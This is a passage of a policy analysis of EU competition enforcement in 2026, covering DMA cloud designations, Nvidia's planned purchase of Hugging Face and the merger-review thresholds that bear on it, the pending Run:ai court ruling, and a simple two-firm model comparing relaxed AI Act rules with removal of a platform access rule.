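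Google must start sharing the data in January 2027, and both decisions can still be challenged in court, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Until the sharing starts, nobody can measure whether the new terms attract more takers than Google's offer did.

### Cloud computing and the 2026 review

Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are the two largest cloud services in the EU. Neither meets the DMA's numerical thresholds, which count users and suit consumer platforms better than services that businesses buy. But the Commission can also designate a gatekeeper after an investigation, and in June 2026 it announced that it intended to do so for both services. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites high switching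 costs and the two companies' AI tools and partnerships, which have become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud.

The Commission confirmed Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers on 8 December 2026 and gave them six months to comply (Novinky.cz, *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery. Amazon a Microsoft čekají přísnější pravidla*, 2026). These were the first DMA designations for cloud services. Amazon had argued that the added burden could make Europe less competitive. According to TechSpot, Microsoft had objected that the Commission was overlooking the growth of Google's cloud and of Gemini. If customers leave Amazon and Microsoft for Google, the cloud market will become less concentrated without gaining a new competitor.

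EU lawmakers wrote the duties in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) mainly with consumer platforms in mind, and the Commission is still examining whether they fit cloud computing. It may make targeted changes through secondary legislation, according to *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie.

In its review of the whole DMA, published on 28 April 2026, the Commission concluded that the law was "fit for purpose" and needed no amendment. Tech Policy Press notes that the review did not add generative AI to the list of services the DMA covers. An AI service can still fall under the law if a gatekeeper builds it into a covered product, as Google does with Gemini in Android, or if it counts as a "virtual assistant", a category already on the list. A stand-alone chatbot might therefore fall outside the law even if it became dominant.

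The Commission's review credits the DMA with helping more than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, to use new tools for transferring data. It also mentions new app stores and messaging services that can exchange messages with WhatsApp. These are signs of entry, but they do not show how many customers the newcomers won. The Commission was also judging a law it enforces, after only two years of compliance.

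Europe can relax the DMA without amending it, by enforcing it slowly. The Open Markets Institute says credible reports suggest the Commission was already delaying decisions because it feared retaliation from the Trump administration. The July and December decisions show that enforcement has not stopped, though they might have come sooner without that pressure.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

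In September 2026 the chip designer Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face, the site for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). The price is roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of about $150 million.

Nvidia and Hugging Face mostly sell different things, so the deal adds almost nothing to the HHI in either market. The concern is that Nvidia could use Hugging Face to protect its position in chips. Developers choose models on Hugging Face's site and download software that runs them. If new models worked on Nvidia's chips on the day of release and on AMD's a month later, many developers would not try AMD's chips. Nvidia might also learn about its rivals' plans from the work they do with Hugging Face before a launch.

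The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face would let it control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The risk may be limited because open models are files that anyone can copy to another website, and Nvidia would lose much of what it paid for if developers stopped trusting Hugging Face. But moving a community is harder than copying files, and developers might not leave if Hugging Face only slightly favored Nvidia's chips.

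#### Why the deal can escape EU review

Whether the European Commission must review a merger depends on the companies' turnover, not the purchase price. Under the main test, the companies must have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. Hugging Face's worldwide turnover is below €250 million, so its purchase by a single company would not meet this test.

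An alternative test lowers the EU figure to €100 million but requires substantial sales in at least three member states, with at least two of the companies each selling more than €25 million in each of those states. Even if we count a dollar as a euro, Hugging Face would have to earn more than two thirds of its revenue in the EU to meet this test. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about any digital company they plan to buy, whatever its size, but Nvidia is not a gatekeeper.

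Sales thresholds are easy to apply and spare thousands of harmless deals from review. They work badly when the target is a young company with many users and little revenue. Germany and Austria therefore also consider the purchase price. Germany can review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations there and the companies meet certain sales tests. A country that reviews a deal can ask the Commission to take over the case. The Commission could then examine the Hugging Face deal even though it falls below the EU's own thresholds.

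#### Possible remedies

Nvidia says that Hugging Face will continue to work with other cloud and chip providers, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). A competition authority could turn this promise into a binding condition. Hugging Face would have to give rival chips the same technical support and visibility as Nvidia's, and keep rival chipmakers' confidential information from Nvidia's staff. An independent trustee could check that Hugging Face complies.

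Such conditions are hard to enforce when the harm consists of small delays. If software for AMD's chips arrives three weeks late, a trustee must work out whether Nvidia caused the delay or the engineers were busy. Banning the deal would avoid that problem, but it would also prevent any benefits, such as money to host more open models.

The Commission would have a stronger legal basis for a ban than it had a year ago. On 9 September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's 2023 decision to stop Booking from buying eTraveli, a Swedish seller of flights. Booking held 60% to 70% of the market for hotel bookings through online agencies, and the two companies barely competed. Schrepel (2026) explains in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* that the court accepted that a gain in market share "limited to a few tenths of a per cent" can be enough for a ban if it helps preserve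 a dominant position. Schrepel thinks the ruling applies only in narrow circumstances, and Booking can still appeal.

Blocking purchases of start-ups can also discourage founders. Suppose a start-up costs €5 million to build and has a 10% chance of being sold for €60 million, but otherwise earns nothing. Its expected value is €6 million, so investors will fund it. If merger control excludes the highest bidder and the price falls to €40 million, the expected value falls to €4 million and investors will not fund it. But *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the drug-industry acquisitions it studied served to stop a competing product. A looser merger policy could therefore bring in more start-ups, but fewer of them might grow into independent rivals.

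### What the Run:ai ruling could change

The General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026 in a case about Nvidia's 2024 purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software lets several jobs share a pool of AI chips. The ruling will affect how the Commission can bring similar deals under review.

Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai fell below the EU's thresholds for merger review, and Italy's ordinary ones, because Run:ai was too small. But Italian law lets the competition authority "call in" some smaller deals that may harm competition. Italy used this power and then referred the case to the European Commission, which approved the deal without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia completed the purchase but challenged the Commission's right to review it.

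The challenge follows a September 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court on the purchase of Grail, a cancer-testing company, by the gene-sequencing company Illumina. The Commission had reviewed the deal at the request of countries that had no power to review it themselves, and the court held that the Commission could not accept such requests. Italy did have a power under its own law, known as a call-in power, so the question now is whether that is enough for the Commission to accept its request.

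If the court says yes, Italy and other countries with similar powers could refer deals to the Commission even when the target has almost no sales in those countries. That would give the Commission another way to review a takeover of Hugging Face, provided a country acts in time and can show that the deal threatens competition on its territory. Companies would face more uncertainty, because the Commission could still review a deal that falls below every published threshold.

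If the court sides with Nvidia, the effect depends on its reasons. If it rules that Italy used its call-in power incorrectly, other countries could still call in deals that fall below their ordinary merger thresholds and refer them to the Commission. If it rules that the Commission may never accept such referrals, the Commission would have to rely mainly on countries where a deal meets the ordinary thresholds, such as Germany and Austria, which have thresholds based on the purchase price. The losing side could appeal, and Nvidia might complete its purchase of Hugging Face before the higher court decides.

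Competition authorities can also examine a completed purchase as a possible abuse by a dominant buyer, even if no merger threshold applied. France's authority said in July that its long investigation of Nvidia was nearly complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). But undoing a merger is much harder than stopping one, especially once the two companies have combined their staff and software.

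### Relaxing access rules compared with relaxing the AI Act

The two-firm example used earlier shows why relaxing AI rules and removing the access rule have different predicted effects. At the start, the large firm owns a platform and must give the small one fair access, and both comply with the AI Act. In the second column, lighter AI rules save each firm 3 per unit. In the last two columns, the AI Act stays but the access rule is gone, and the large firm raises its rival's costs by charging it fees or giving it worse technical access.

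| | Both rules in force | Lighter AI rules, both save 3 | No access rule, rival pays 10 more | No access rule, rival pays 22.5 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, large firm | 30 | 31 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Sales, small firm | 15 | 16 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Price | 55 | 53 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| HHI | 5,556 | 5,509 | 6,800 | 10,000 |

As before, equal savings from lighter AI rules lower the price and slightly reduce concentration. Relaxing the access rule raises both and, at the extreme, leaves a monopoly. The example omits investment, so it cannot show whether the large firm would use its greater freedom to release products sooner or build better ones.

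Companies' behavior gives some support to the direction of this prediction. Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp and then charged them, and Google's search data offer was too limited to attract meaningful use. Both had an incentive to restrict rivals and did so when they believed the law allowed it. There is much less evidence about the size of the effect. Europe has not repealed an access rule of this kind, the browser figures come mostly from companies that gained, and the new duties for Android, search data and cloud services start only in 2027.

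The effect of each kind of rule on competition also depends on the other. A start-up that saved €200,000 on AI Act compliance would lose more than it saved if a platform then charged it €300,000 to reach its customers. Likewise, access to every Android phone in Europe is of no use to a company that cannot afford to certify its product. Lighter AI rules are therefore more likely to bring in competitors if the Commission keeps enforcing the DMA and merger control, at least where a start-up depends on a dominant company's platform.
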